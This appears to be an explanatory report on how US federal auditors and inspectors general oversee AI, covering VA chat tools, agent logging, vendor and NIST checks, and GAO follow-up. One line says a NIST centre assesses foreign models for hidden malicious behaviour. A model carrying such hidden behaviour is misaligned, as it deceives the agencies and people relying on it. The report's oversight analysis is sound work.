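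A second group of officials could judge the same cases without seeing the model's recommendations. If they get 80 percent right, the model's wrong answers are probably misleading people who would have done better alone. Psychologists call this automation bias, and telling staff to be careful may not fix it.

Reviewers also need the authority to act on the errors they notice. Auditors should read the rules on overrides and then try the software. If reviewers can accept a recommendation with one click but need a written justification and a supervisor's signature to reject it, those with a daily quota will tend to accept. Auditors can check how often supervisors reversed recent overrides, and ask reviewers in private whether rejecting a recommendation has ever counted against them. Someone must also be able to stop the whole system, which is realistic only if the office can do the work without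 it.

### When there are too few people to supervise

A human in the loop is a person who approves an AI system's actions before they take effect. At a conference on 21 October 2026, Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the US Agriculture Department, called keeping one "untenable" because of cuts to staff and contract support. Will (2026) writes in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts* that Rojas wanted AI tools to do the work and then report back.

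Rojas's conditions were that AI agents should have minimal privileges and a minimal role, and should run unsupervised only where the agency has a very good risk management framework, has analysed its networks and has an isolated zone to protect them. Another condition was that the agency should monitor the networks and tools continuously.

These conditions are sensible but mostly concern security. An agent that can open only loan files could still wrongly reject a farmer's application, and nothing on the network would look unusual. The agency would have to check a sample of the agent's decisions to notice the error.

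Officials from other agencies described different approaches. Ajay Phogat, an adviser at Customs and Border Protection, favoured keeping humans in the loop and compared deploying AI to giving a child a gun, because the giver is responsible for the consequences. The National Nuclear Security Administration uses only particular models and monitors them continuously. An official from the National Institutes of Health described building infrastructure that can apply policies on data and spending. The State Department trains new foreign service officers on which AI tools they may use and how.

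Rojas was giving an opinion at a conference, not announcing department policy. If the department did remove people from a high-impact use, auditors could cite M-25-21's requirement for human oversight, though they would have to argue about what oversight is "suitable". A staff shortage doesn't make an unsupervised system any safer, but an agency that can't review every case could review a random sample along with the cases where an error would do the most harm.

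### Why general-purpose models are harder to audit

Auditors know what a correct output looks like for a tax model because it does one task. A general-purpose model, such as the language model behind a chat tool, has no fixed task. One employee may use it to shorten an email, and another to decide which claim to pay. Auditors therefore first have to find out what people use it for.

If the agency keeps records of staff conversations with the model, auditors can sample them. Suppose staff have a million conversations a month, and 15 of a random 500, or 3 percent, involve decisions about benefits. That suggests about 30,000 such conversations a month, with a plausible range of 15,000 to 45,000. The auditors can then treat benefits decisions as a separate use case and test the model with benefits questions.

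A general-purpose model can also fail in more ways because it can do more. A model that scores tax returns can only get the score wrong, whereas a chat tool might invent a regulation, give dangerous medical advice or write insecure code. No test can cover everything staff might ask, so auditors have to focus on common uses and on those where mistakes do the most damage.

#### Vendor updates

A vendor can change a model while auditors are still working on it. A new General Services Administration contract clause, in effect since 19 October 2026, partly addresses this. It covers purchases of language models, chatbots and agents that handle government data, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that vendors must give notice within seven days of a change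 that makes the model materially more biased, less safe, less truthful or worse at its work.

An update that improves a model on average can still make it worse at one agency's task, and the vendor may not know. Agencies can check for this by repeating the same test questions after every update. Suppose a model answered 184 of 200 questions correctly before an update and 186 afterwards. The new version may have corrected 14 wrong answers but missed 12 questions that the old version got right. If most of those 12 were about appeal deadlines, the agency should not use the new version for letters about appeals.

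#### Agents

An agent may take dozens of steps to finish a task. If each step has a 99 percent chance of success and the agent never corrects its mistakes, it will complete 50 steps without an error only about 61 percent of the time. Agents correct some of their mistakes, so the actual success rate could be higher, but auditors cannot infer it from a test of single answers.

The final result may also look fine even though the agent made a mistake along the way, such as deleting a record it mistook for a duplicate. Auditors therefore need a log of every step, including which files the agent opened, what it changed and whose permission it had. They should check where a person has to approve an action, and whether that approval comes before anything irreversible.

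The Defense Department use cases that GAO examined in its October 2026 review already included agentic AI and automatic target recognition.

### Chat tools in veterans' care

The Office of Inspector General (OIG) at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) encountered several of these problems. VA lets staff use two general-purpose chat tools, VA GPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, with patients' information. VA OIG's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026) found that staff were using the tools for clinical work, although they were not designed for it.

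VA could not measure how widespread this was, so the inspectors looked at an application in which staff shared their prompts, the instructions they type into a chat tool. They classed 79 of the 135 prompts as clinical, including 56 for writing clinical notes and 17 for summaries. These numbers are good evidence that clinical use occurs, but not of how common it is, because staff chose which prompts to share.

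VA had not classified either tool as high-impact. It had classified Ambient AI Scribe, which listens to a patient's visit and drafts the notes, as high-impact and had applied safeguards to it, such as testing before deployment. Many of the shared prompts were used for similar work without those safeguards.

The inspectors rejected a comparison by VA's AI leaders between the chat tools and search engines, because a search engine finds existing pages, while a chat tool writes new text that can end up in a patient's record. According to Nextgov's *VA’s AI chatbots not designated high-impact, despite clinical use, watchdog says* (2026), a VA official had earlier argued that clinicians use AI only as a support tool and that staff always make the decisions about care. However, a doctor who relies on an AI summary for those decisions may not know that it left out an allergy.

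VA classed 215 of its 367 AI use cases as high-impact, so it does not generally avoid the label. One of its AI leaders told the inspectors that the guidance was to minimise unnecessary bureaucratic oversight and "push risk management down to the lowest reasonable level". M-25-21 does tell agencies to remove unnecessary bureaucracy, but VA OIG pointed out that the memo also requires risk management in proportion to the expected risks.

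#### What the inspectors could and could not establish

The inspectors searched VA's patient safety reporting system, which receives about 180,000 reports a year, and found no mention of AI. This is weak evidence of safety, because the system had no category for AI and VA had no way to identify which records AI had helped to write. A safety manager might record that a patient got the wrong dose without knowing that the error began in a chat tool's summary.

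The inspectors also cited a study that found a 1.5 percent rate of hallucinations, or false statements presented as fact, in AI-written clinical notes. The study rated 44 percent of them as serious enough to affect diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected. It did not test VA's tools, and the inspectors did not measure their error rates. The review is strong evidence that VA lacked safeguards, but it did not show that the tools had harmed anyone.

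The tools were also changing. Neither could search the web during the review, but VA later reported that Copilot Chat could. A test from January would therefore be weak evidence of how Copilot Chat answers questions it can now look up.

VA OIG's *Review of VHA's Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that VHA had no formal way to identify, track or resolve risks from generative AI. The inspectors published this warning in January, before the full report was ready. VA then gave its patient safety centre a seat on an AI subcommittee and planned to add an AI category to the reporting system.

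The June report recommended that VA define the permitted clinical uses of chat tools, consider giving them the same safeguards as other high-impact AI, and include AI in its patient safety programmes. VA agreed to the first recommendation in principle and to the other two in full. The target date for all three is April 2027, and VA OIG lists them as open on its web page for the report.

### What outside checks of purchased models cover

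Other organisations check the products that agencies buy, so VA did not have to investigate Copilot Chat from scratch. Each check has a limited purpose.

#### Security assessments

The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), which Congress wrote into law in 2022, assesses the security of cloud services. Agencies usually reach a vendor's language model through such a service. Assessors check, among other things, who can log in, how the vendor encrypts data and how it repairs known weaknesses. Agencies can reuse the assessment instead of each doing their own.

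Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, notes that FedRAMP authorisation would catch security vulnerabilities but would not help detect bias. It also doesn't establish whether the model's answers are correct, so a chat tool could keep a patient's records secure and still summarise them wrongly.

#### Evaluations by NIST's testing centre

CAISI, NIST's centre for AI testing, had been renamed CAISSI by October 2026. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre makes voluntary agreements with AI developers and leads unclassified evaluations of AI capabilities that may threaten national security, especially in cybersecurity, biology and chemical weapons. It also assesses foreign models, including for hidden malicious behaviour.

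In one recent assessment, CAISI examined the capabilities, security and safeguards of GLM-5.2, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. CAISI also compared it with earlier advanced models from the United States and China. An agency could reasonably use such a report to decide whether to allow a model at all.

The centre's work with Scale AI is narrower still. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve good or harmful purposes. Scale tested about 30 advanced models on it, and the best got roughly 67 percent right. Models mostly answered even when they identified that a question might be dangerous. Scale keeps the questions private so that developers cannot train on them. The results help assess chemical risks, but they don't show whether a model can explain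 a benefits rule.

The centre's agreement with the General Services Administration is closer to what agencies ordinarily need. Executive Gov reports that the centre will help with guidelines for testing before deployment, methods for evaluating how people work with AI on the USAi platform, and tools for measuring performance after deployment. This would help agencies check their own systems, but it would not replace an audit.

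Outsiders have little information about the federal government's voluntary framework for testing AI models. In 2026 the Trump administration declined to release key documents about it, despite an agreement that followed a freedom-of-information lawsuit, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

#### Vendor documents under M-26-04

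OMB added rules for buying large language models in December 2025. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (M-26-04; Vought, 2025) requires contracts to address two principles. Models should be truthful when people ask for facts and politically neutral unless the user asks otherwise.

Agencies must request at least four things from the vendor:

- A policy on acceptable uses.
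- A model, system or data card, which summarises matters such as training, known risks and test scores.
- Resources that help people use the model properly.
- A way for users to report outputs that violate the principles.

An agency can ask for more, such as the vendor's bias tests and how it ran them. Where practicable, the agency should avoid forcing vendors to reveal sensitive technical data such as the model's parameters. Vought acknowledges that an agency buying through a reseller may get less information, because it depends on whether the original developer is willing to help.

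Hickok, of the advocacy group Center for AI and Digital Policy, objects that vendors evaluate themselves. M-26-04 does not require independent evaluation of the models or specify how detailed a card must be, so one vendor might supply pages of test results and another a few general statements. This worry is reasonable because vendors disclosed little in the GovAI Coalition's FactSheets, although federal agencies can make the documents a condition of payment.

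Another gap is that agencies have to change existing contracts only where practicable, although they should do so before exercising an option to extend them. Hickok argues that this leaves many of the government's largest AI deployments without the new safeguards in the meantime.

M-26-04 remains in force and will expire in December 2027 unless OMB extends it. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. The Energy Department issued mandatory department-wide requirements in May (DOE, 2026). According to Harper (2026), the Pentagon issued contract templates on 20 October and told its buyers that compliance was mandatory. The General Services Administration's new clause mostly drops the phrase "unbiased AI principles" and calls for "reasonable efforts" from vendors towards accuracy and objectivity. It also lets the government run its own automated assessments of a model,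 which could provide better evidence than a vendor's card.

### Checking a model and auditing its use

| Check | Main question | What remains for the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| FedRAMP assessment | Does the cloud service protect data? | Whether the answers are right and fair |
| Evaluation by NIST's centre | Is the model capable, secure or dangerous? | Whether it suits this agency's task |
| Vendor documents under M-26-04 | What does the vendor report about the model? | Whether the claims are true and apply to this use |
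| Audit of the agency's use | Does the system work here, with these people and cases? | Faults inside the model that the agency's cases never expose |

The VA inspectors used Copilot Chat themselves to help review interview transcripts and other evidence. They tested their prompts beforehand, checked the output against the original material and did not let AI decide their findings. A clinician might use the same tool to summarise a patient's history and have no time to read the full record. A test of the underlying model would give the same result for both uses, though the clinician's is much riskier.

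Auditors could examine the clinician's use by having other clinicians compare a random sample of summaries with the patients' records. They would count serious omissions and false statements, check how many the treating clinician had corrected, and find out whether any had affected care. They could rely on an existing security assessment of the cloud service if it was still current.

They would also need to confirm that any outside test covered the version the hospital uses. A vendor's model card for a March release is weak evidence about an update the hospital received in September.

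## Reporting findings, following up, and what audits have changed

Suppose auditors check 200 of the hospital chat tool's summaries and find that 12 left out an allergy or a current medicine. Patients are no safer until the hospital changes how clinicians use the tool, and the auditors cannot make that change themselves. They can report the problem, recommend a remedy and return later to check what the hospital did.

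### From draft to public record

Auditors send the agency a draft report. Officials can correct factual errors in the draft and accept or dispute the recommendations. The auditors then revise the report or explain why they still disagree.

In December 2023, GAO made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies about following federal AI requirements. Ten agencies agreed, three agreed in part, four took no position and two rejected one recommendation each, according to GAO's later summary. After OMB received a draft of the report, President Biden issued Executive Order 14110, which set deadlines for OMB's AI guidance. OMB then objected to a recommendation that it publish a roadmap for that guidance. GAO kept the recommendation but amended its report to note that the order would satisfy it.

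Once a report is public, the agency's head has 180 days to tell Congress in writing what the agency is doing about the recommendations. GAO lists each recommendation in a public database and generally checks on it at least once a year. It closes a recommendation when the agency shows that it has acted, or when the recommendation no longer applies, so a closed recommendation may not have been implemented. For example, HSToday's *GAO* reports that by July 2026, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) had implemented five of its 39 priority recommendations from May 2025, and GAO had closed two others as no longer valid.

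### Writing a recommendation that can be checked

In the tax example, the auditors might write, "The IRS should strengthen its oversight of the model." The IRS could hold one meeting and report that it had done so. A better version would be:

> By 30 June 2027, the director of the office that runs the model should begin a quarterly check. Staff who did not build the model should draw a random sample of 400 flagged returns that examiners have finished reviewing, and record how many needed a correction. If fewer than 220 needed one, the director should retrain or suspend the model within 90 days.

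The 60 percent goal would mean 240 corrections a quarter, but a model that meets the goal on average will often fall slightly short by chance. It would fall below 220 in only about one quarter out of 50. The auditors can decide whether the IRS has finished by asking for the first few results, rechecking some of the returns and seeing whether the IRS acted on any low result.

A very precise recommendation can commit an agency to a poor method, and auditors who design a control may later have to judge their own design. Auditors can reduce both risks by stating the result they want and the evidence they will accept, then letting the agency propose another way to achieve that result.

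Recommendations should also name the post responsible for each fix, because people leave. Bureaucracy Times' *The VA Said Its Chatbots Were Like Search Engines* (2026) reports that the officials responsible for fixing the Department of Veterans Affairs' chat tools by April 2027 have already left.

### When evidence is missing

The Yellow Book requires auditors to report significant limits on their work, including denied or long-delayed access to records. A useful description of these limits specifies what the auditors requested, what they received and which question they could not answer.

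Suppose auditors request 12 months of logs from a benefits agency and receive eight. The statement "We found no evidence that officials approved claims without opening the files" would be true but misleading. A better statement would be, "The agency did not provide logs for May through August, so we could not determine whether officials approved claims in those months without opening the files. We found no such approvals in the other eight months."

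An audit that finds no problem is reassuring only if it would probably have found one that was there. Suppose auditors initially think there is a 50 percent chance that a model has a serious fault. If their test would catch the fault 90 percent of the time and finds nothing, the chance of a fault falls to about 9 percent (0.05 ÷ 0.55). If missing records leave them only a 10 percent chance of catching it, the same result lowers the chance of a fault to just 47 percent (0.45 ÷ 0.95).

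GAO's audit of DOGE and the search for AI in veterans' patient safety reports were closer to the second case.

### What happened to GAO's AI recommendations

GAO has closed all eight recommendations from its homeland security audit, marking them as implemented. GAO's notes show that DHS and its cybersecurity agency, CISA, acted on them between September 2024 and January 2025, within a year of the report.

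Agencies have been much slower to implement the government-wide recommendations. By July 2025, 19 months after GAO made them, they had implemented four of the 35, and 16 of the 19 agencies had not implemented any.

| Recommendations | Share implemented | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| All GAO recommendations, reported in November 2023 | 75% | Four years |
| All GAO recommendations, fiscal year 2024 | 70% | Four years |
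| All GAO recommendations, fiscal year 2025 | 77% | Five years |
| GAO recommendations to DHS, reported in November 2023 | 84% | Four years |
| DHS cybersecurity AI, 2024 | 8 of 8 | Less than a year |
| Government-wide AI requirements, 2023 | 4 of 35 (11%) | 19 months |
| Pentagon AI strategy and inventory, 2022 | 6 of 7 | More than four years |

The November 2023 figures come from GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2024), a letter to DHS. The 77 percent is from GAO's *Performance and Accountability Report* for fiscal year 2025, which set a target of 80 percent. That year, GAO began counting after five years instead of four because agencies were taking longer to deal with complex problems that often involve several of them. If GAO counts back from the year of each report, the 70 and 77 percent both describe recommendations made in fiscal year 2020. The increase would then come from the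 extra year, not from agencies becoming more responsive.

The homeland security result is more impressive for its speed than for its success rate, which is good but not extraordinary. If each recommendation had the department's usual 84 percent chance of success, all eight would succeed about a quarter of the time.

The 11 percent figure is far below 75 percent, but agencies had 19 months instead of four years. A fair comparison will be possible in December 2027. Some agencies may also have acted since July 2025, especially as they have published new inventories.

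Much of the work GAO asked for was not very hard. It had asked 15 agencies to complete their AI inventories. According to GAO's status notes, seven agencies had expected to carry out at least one recommendation by the end of January 2025, but none had done so by July. Changing instructions probably contributed to the delays. The Transportation Department, for example, submitted an inventory that followed an earlier year's instructions, so GAO left that recommendation open.

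### Why a closed recommendation may not mean a better system

The recommendations to CISA were mostly for documents and procedures, and CISA produced them. It wrote a monitoring plan and testing procedures, defined who was responsible for the tool that scans for personal information, and created a dashboard that analysts check monthly. These are real improvements because they give managers a routine for noticing problems.

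But at least one of the gaps that GAO found remains. GAO had faulted CISA for keeping no record of the data used to develop the tool. It closed this recommendation based on a document that describes how outside partners now send threat reports to CISA, and in what format. As GAO describes it, the document does not establish what data the original developers used, and it may be impossible to find out.

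CISA also tracks how many items the tool flags, how often it flags something wrongly and how long reports take to go out. It tests the tool on samples that format names and numbers in different ways. GAO's notes on the closures don't include a rate of missed personal information, so the public still cannot tell how many employees' names get through.

An agency can fix a process without fixing its result, as DHS did with its AI inventory. GAO closed its recommendation that DHS verify inventory entries after the department wrote guidance making a manager in each division responsible for accuracy. But as of July 2025, GAO still listed DHS among the agencies that had not carried out any of the government-wide recommendations made to them, one of which was to complete the inventory.

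A change can also disappear after GAO closes a recommendation. GAO closed its recommendation on OMB's roadmap, one of the four government-wide recommendations it counted as implemented, because of Executive Order 14110, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. Agencies can also abandon the project that a recommendation was meant to improve. GAO had recommended that the Defense Department plan how to develop a shared AI platform and bring users onto it. The department later dropped the platform, but GAO closed the recommendation because officials had produced a roadmap and adopted alternatives. Closing it was reasonable if the alternatives met the same need, which GAO concluded mainly from a department memo.

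Auditors could learn more by measuring the same thing before and after an agency makes changes. Suppose they found personal information in 20 of 1,000 reports that CISA's tool had cleared for release, and later in eight of a new sample of 1,000. Chance alone would rarely produce such a large drop. They would still have to rule out other causes, such as companies removing more names before sending the reports.

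GAO asks its staff to document cause and effect before it takes credit for a benefit. In November 2026, GAO reported $62.5 billion in financial benefits and 1,296 other improvements for the fiscal year. GAO decides what to count, but it relies mainly on outside estimates for the financial benefits.

### What gives a finding force

GAO can evaluate programmes and recommend changes, but neither GAO nor an inspector general can order an agency to make them. Agencies act on findings partly because they agree with them and partly because others can impose consequences if they don't.

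Congress has the strongest tools. It can turn a recommendation into law or withhold part of an agency's budget until the agency complies. In 2025, for example, it gave nine more years to a data centre that looks for fraud in pandemic programmes. GAO had recommended making the centre permanent.

OMB can include an audit recommendation in its instructions to agencies. In 2022, GAO recommended that the Defense Department develop a plan to complete its AI inventory. GAO closed the recommendation after OMB asked the department for a plan to track its AI spending. This works less well when OMB is itself under review or opposes the recommendation.

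Courts do not enforce audit recommendations, but someone who sues over a denied benefit may be able to use an audit as evidence that the agency knew its model was unreliable.

Publicity can prompt an agency to respond even when no law requires it to, as when the IRS responded to outside research on racial disparities in its tax audits. GAO also draws attention to its work through congressional hearings, but its executives testified only 46 times in fiscal year 2025, about half the target of 90, partly because committees held fewer hearings. Members of Congress and witnesses cited GAO's work in more than 185 other hearings.

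GAO also writes to agency heads every year about the recommendations it considers most important. DHS implemented 16 of 42 such recommendations between June 2023 and August 2024, but only five of 39 over about the same length of time from May 2025. The remaining recommendations may have been harder to implement, so the slowdown alone does not prove that the department has become less cooperative.

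#### GAO's request to Congress about the Pentagon

In October 2026, GAO suggested that Congress consider ordering the Defense Department to carry out earlier AI recommendations. As well as the AI workforce, these covered how the military services and other defence organisations should work together on AI, which GAO had recommended defining in March 2022.

The department agreed to the 2022 recommendation. In September 2024, officials expected to publish a charter for the chief digital and AI officer the next month, followed by a directive on everyone's roles. They issued the charter that November but had not published the directive by August 2025. That month, the department moved the AI office under a different official, so both documents had to be revised. In August 2026, officials told GAO they expected to finish both by April 2027, five years after the department agreed to the recommendation.

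The reorganisation is a fair excuse for some of the delay, since a directive written earlier would have described the wrong chain of command. But the department had more than three years before the reorganisation to write one, and its agreement has plainly not been enough to get it done.

Congress does not have to act on GAO's suggestion. If it chooses to, it could set a deadline in the annual defence authorisation act and require a progress report. A legal duty would also remain in force if the department's leadership or AI strategy changed.

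### Auditors' independence since 2025

An auditor who follows up on findings repeatedly criticises officials who may have influence over the auditor's job. In 2025, President Trump removed 17 Senate-confirmed inspectors general, including those at Veterans Affairs and the Small Business Administration. The White House cited "changing priorities" in its dismissal emails that January, and Trump described such removals as common.

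In September 2025, federal judge Ana Reyes ruled that the January removals were unlawful because Trump had not given Congress 30 days' notice and specific reasons. But she declined to reinstate the eight inspectors general who had sued, partly because Trump could have given the notice and removed them again. The law can therefore delay a removal and force the President to explain it, but it does not stop a determined President from removing an inspector general.

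The administration's general argument is reasonable, since a President is responsible for the executive branch and a biased inspector general would be a problem. But Congress cannot tell from a phrase like "changing priorities" whether a particular official was biased or simply unwelcome.

Even after the removals, the offices at Veterans Affairs and the Small Business Administration both published critical reviews of AI in 2026. These reviews are good evidence that their staff can still criticise an agency, but they don't show which audits, if any, staff were too afraid to start.

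Orice Williams Brown has been GAO's acting head while the Senate considers Eric Ueland, the OMB deputy director whom Trump chose to be the next Comptroller General, who heads GAO. GAO began both the homeland security audit and its 2025 review of AI requirements on the Comptroller General's own authority. Without any change in the law, a new head could decide not to begin such audits, although Congress could still order them. Officials at OMB, Ueland's current office, declined to meet GAO for the 2025 review, and OMB did not respond to a request for comments on the draft.

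### Money and technical staff

In October 2025, OMB withheld funds from the council that supports federal inspectors general. An OMB spokesperson said inspectors general had become corrupt and partisan. OMB released some of the money the following month.

House appropriators proposed cutting GAO's budget roughly in half in 2025, but Congress kept it at about $812 million. GAO had the equivalent of 3,556 full-time staff in fiscal year 2025, only 20 fewer than the year before. The government's latest inventory lists about as many AI use cases, and most GAO staff audit other things. During the autumn 2025 shutdown, the vast majority of GAO's staff could not work at all.

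Staff with technical skills are scarcer than staff in general. In 2023, GAO told Congress that the federal government had a severe shortage of people with AI expertise. Taka Ariga, the chief data scientist who presented GAO's AI framework to the public, has since left that post.

GAO re-established its chief technology officer position in June 2026 and has a group of staff who share methods for auditing AI. But according to GAO's *AI Strategy* (2026), its leaders are still identifying what AI workforce the agency needs. GAO has pressed the Pentagon to do similar planning for its own AI workforce.

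A staff shortage can also distort what auditors examine. An office without data scientists can still check for a missing signature, but it may avoid testing a model. That would produce more recommendations about paperwork, which agencies can close without making the model more accurate.

### How auditors use AI themselves

AI could relieve some of the shortage. The Veterans Affairs inspector general's office used Copilot Chat in its review of clinical chat tools and also uses it to help compile audits of healthcare facilities, according to *VA watchdog uses AI to help compile healthcare facility audits* (Graham, 2026). *The VA Tracks Involuntary Mental Health Holds on Spreadsheets* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026) reports that the office also used it in a national review of involuntary mental health holds. That review found that 64 percent of facilities did not track the holds at all.

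Inspectors can correct mistakes in an AI summary by checking it against the original evidence. Looking up every statement in the summary will catch invented statements, but inspectors have to read whole transcripts to find omissions. Suppose Copilot Chat summarises 300 interviews, and inspectors read 60 randomly chosen transcripts and find that three summaries omitted something important. That suggests about 15 of the 300 summaries have important omissions, but the number could plausibly be from three to about 40. If one of the missing passages could change a finding, the inspectors should read the remaining transcripts.

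GAO has set similar rules for itself. Staff must review AI-generated material before using it in an audit, base it on sources they can verify, and disclose it. GAO also says that AI cannot replace site visits and other first-hand evidence.

GAO promises to meet the standards it applies to other agencies, but it has not finished building the system to do so. It rates its own AI work as "foundational" on data and infrastructure and "developing" in four other areas. The highest rating on its scale is "advanced". It has not yet set thresholds for judging its AI projects as a group or updated its data reliability checks to cover AI-generated information.
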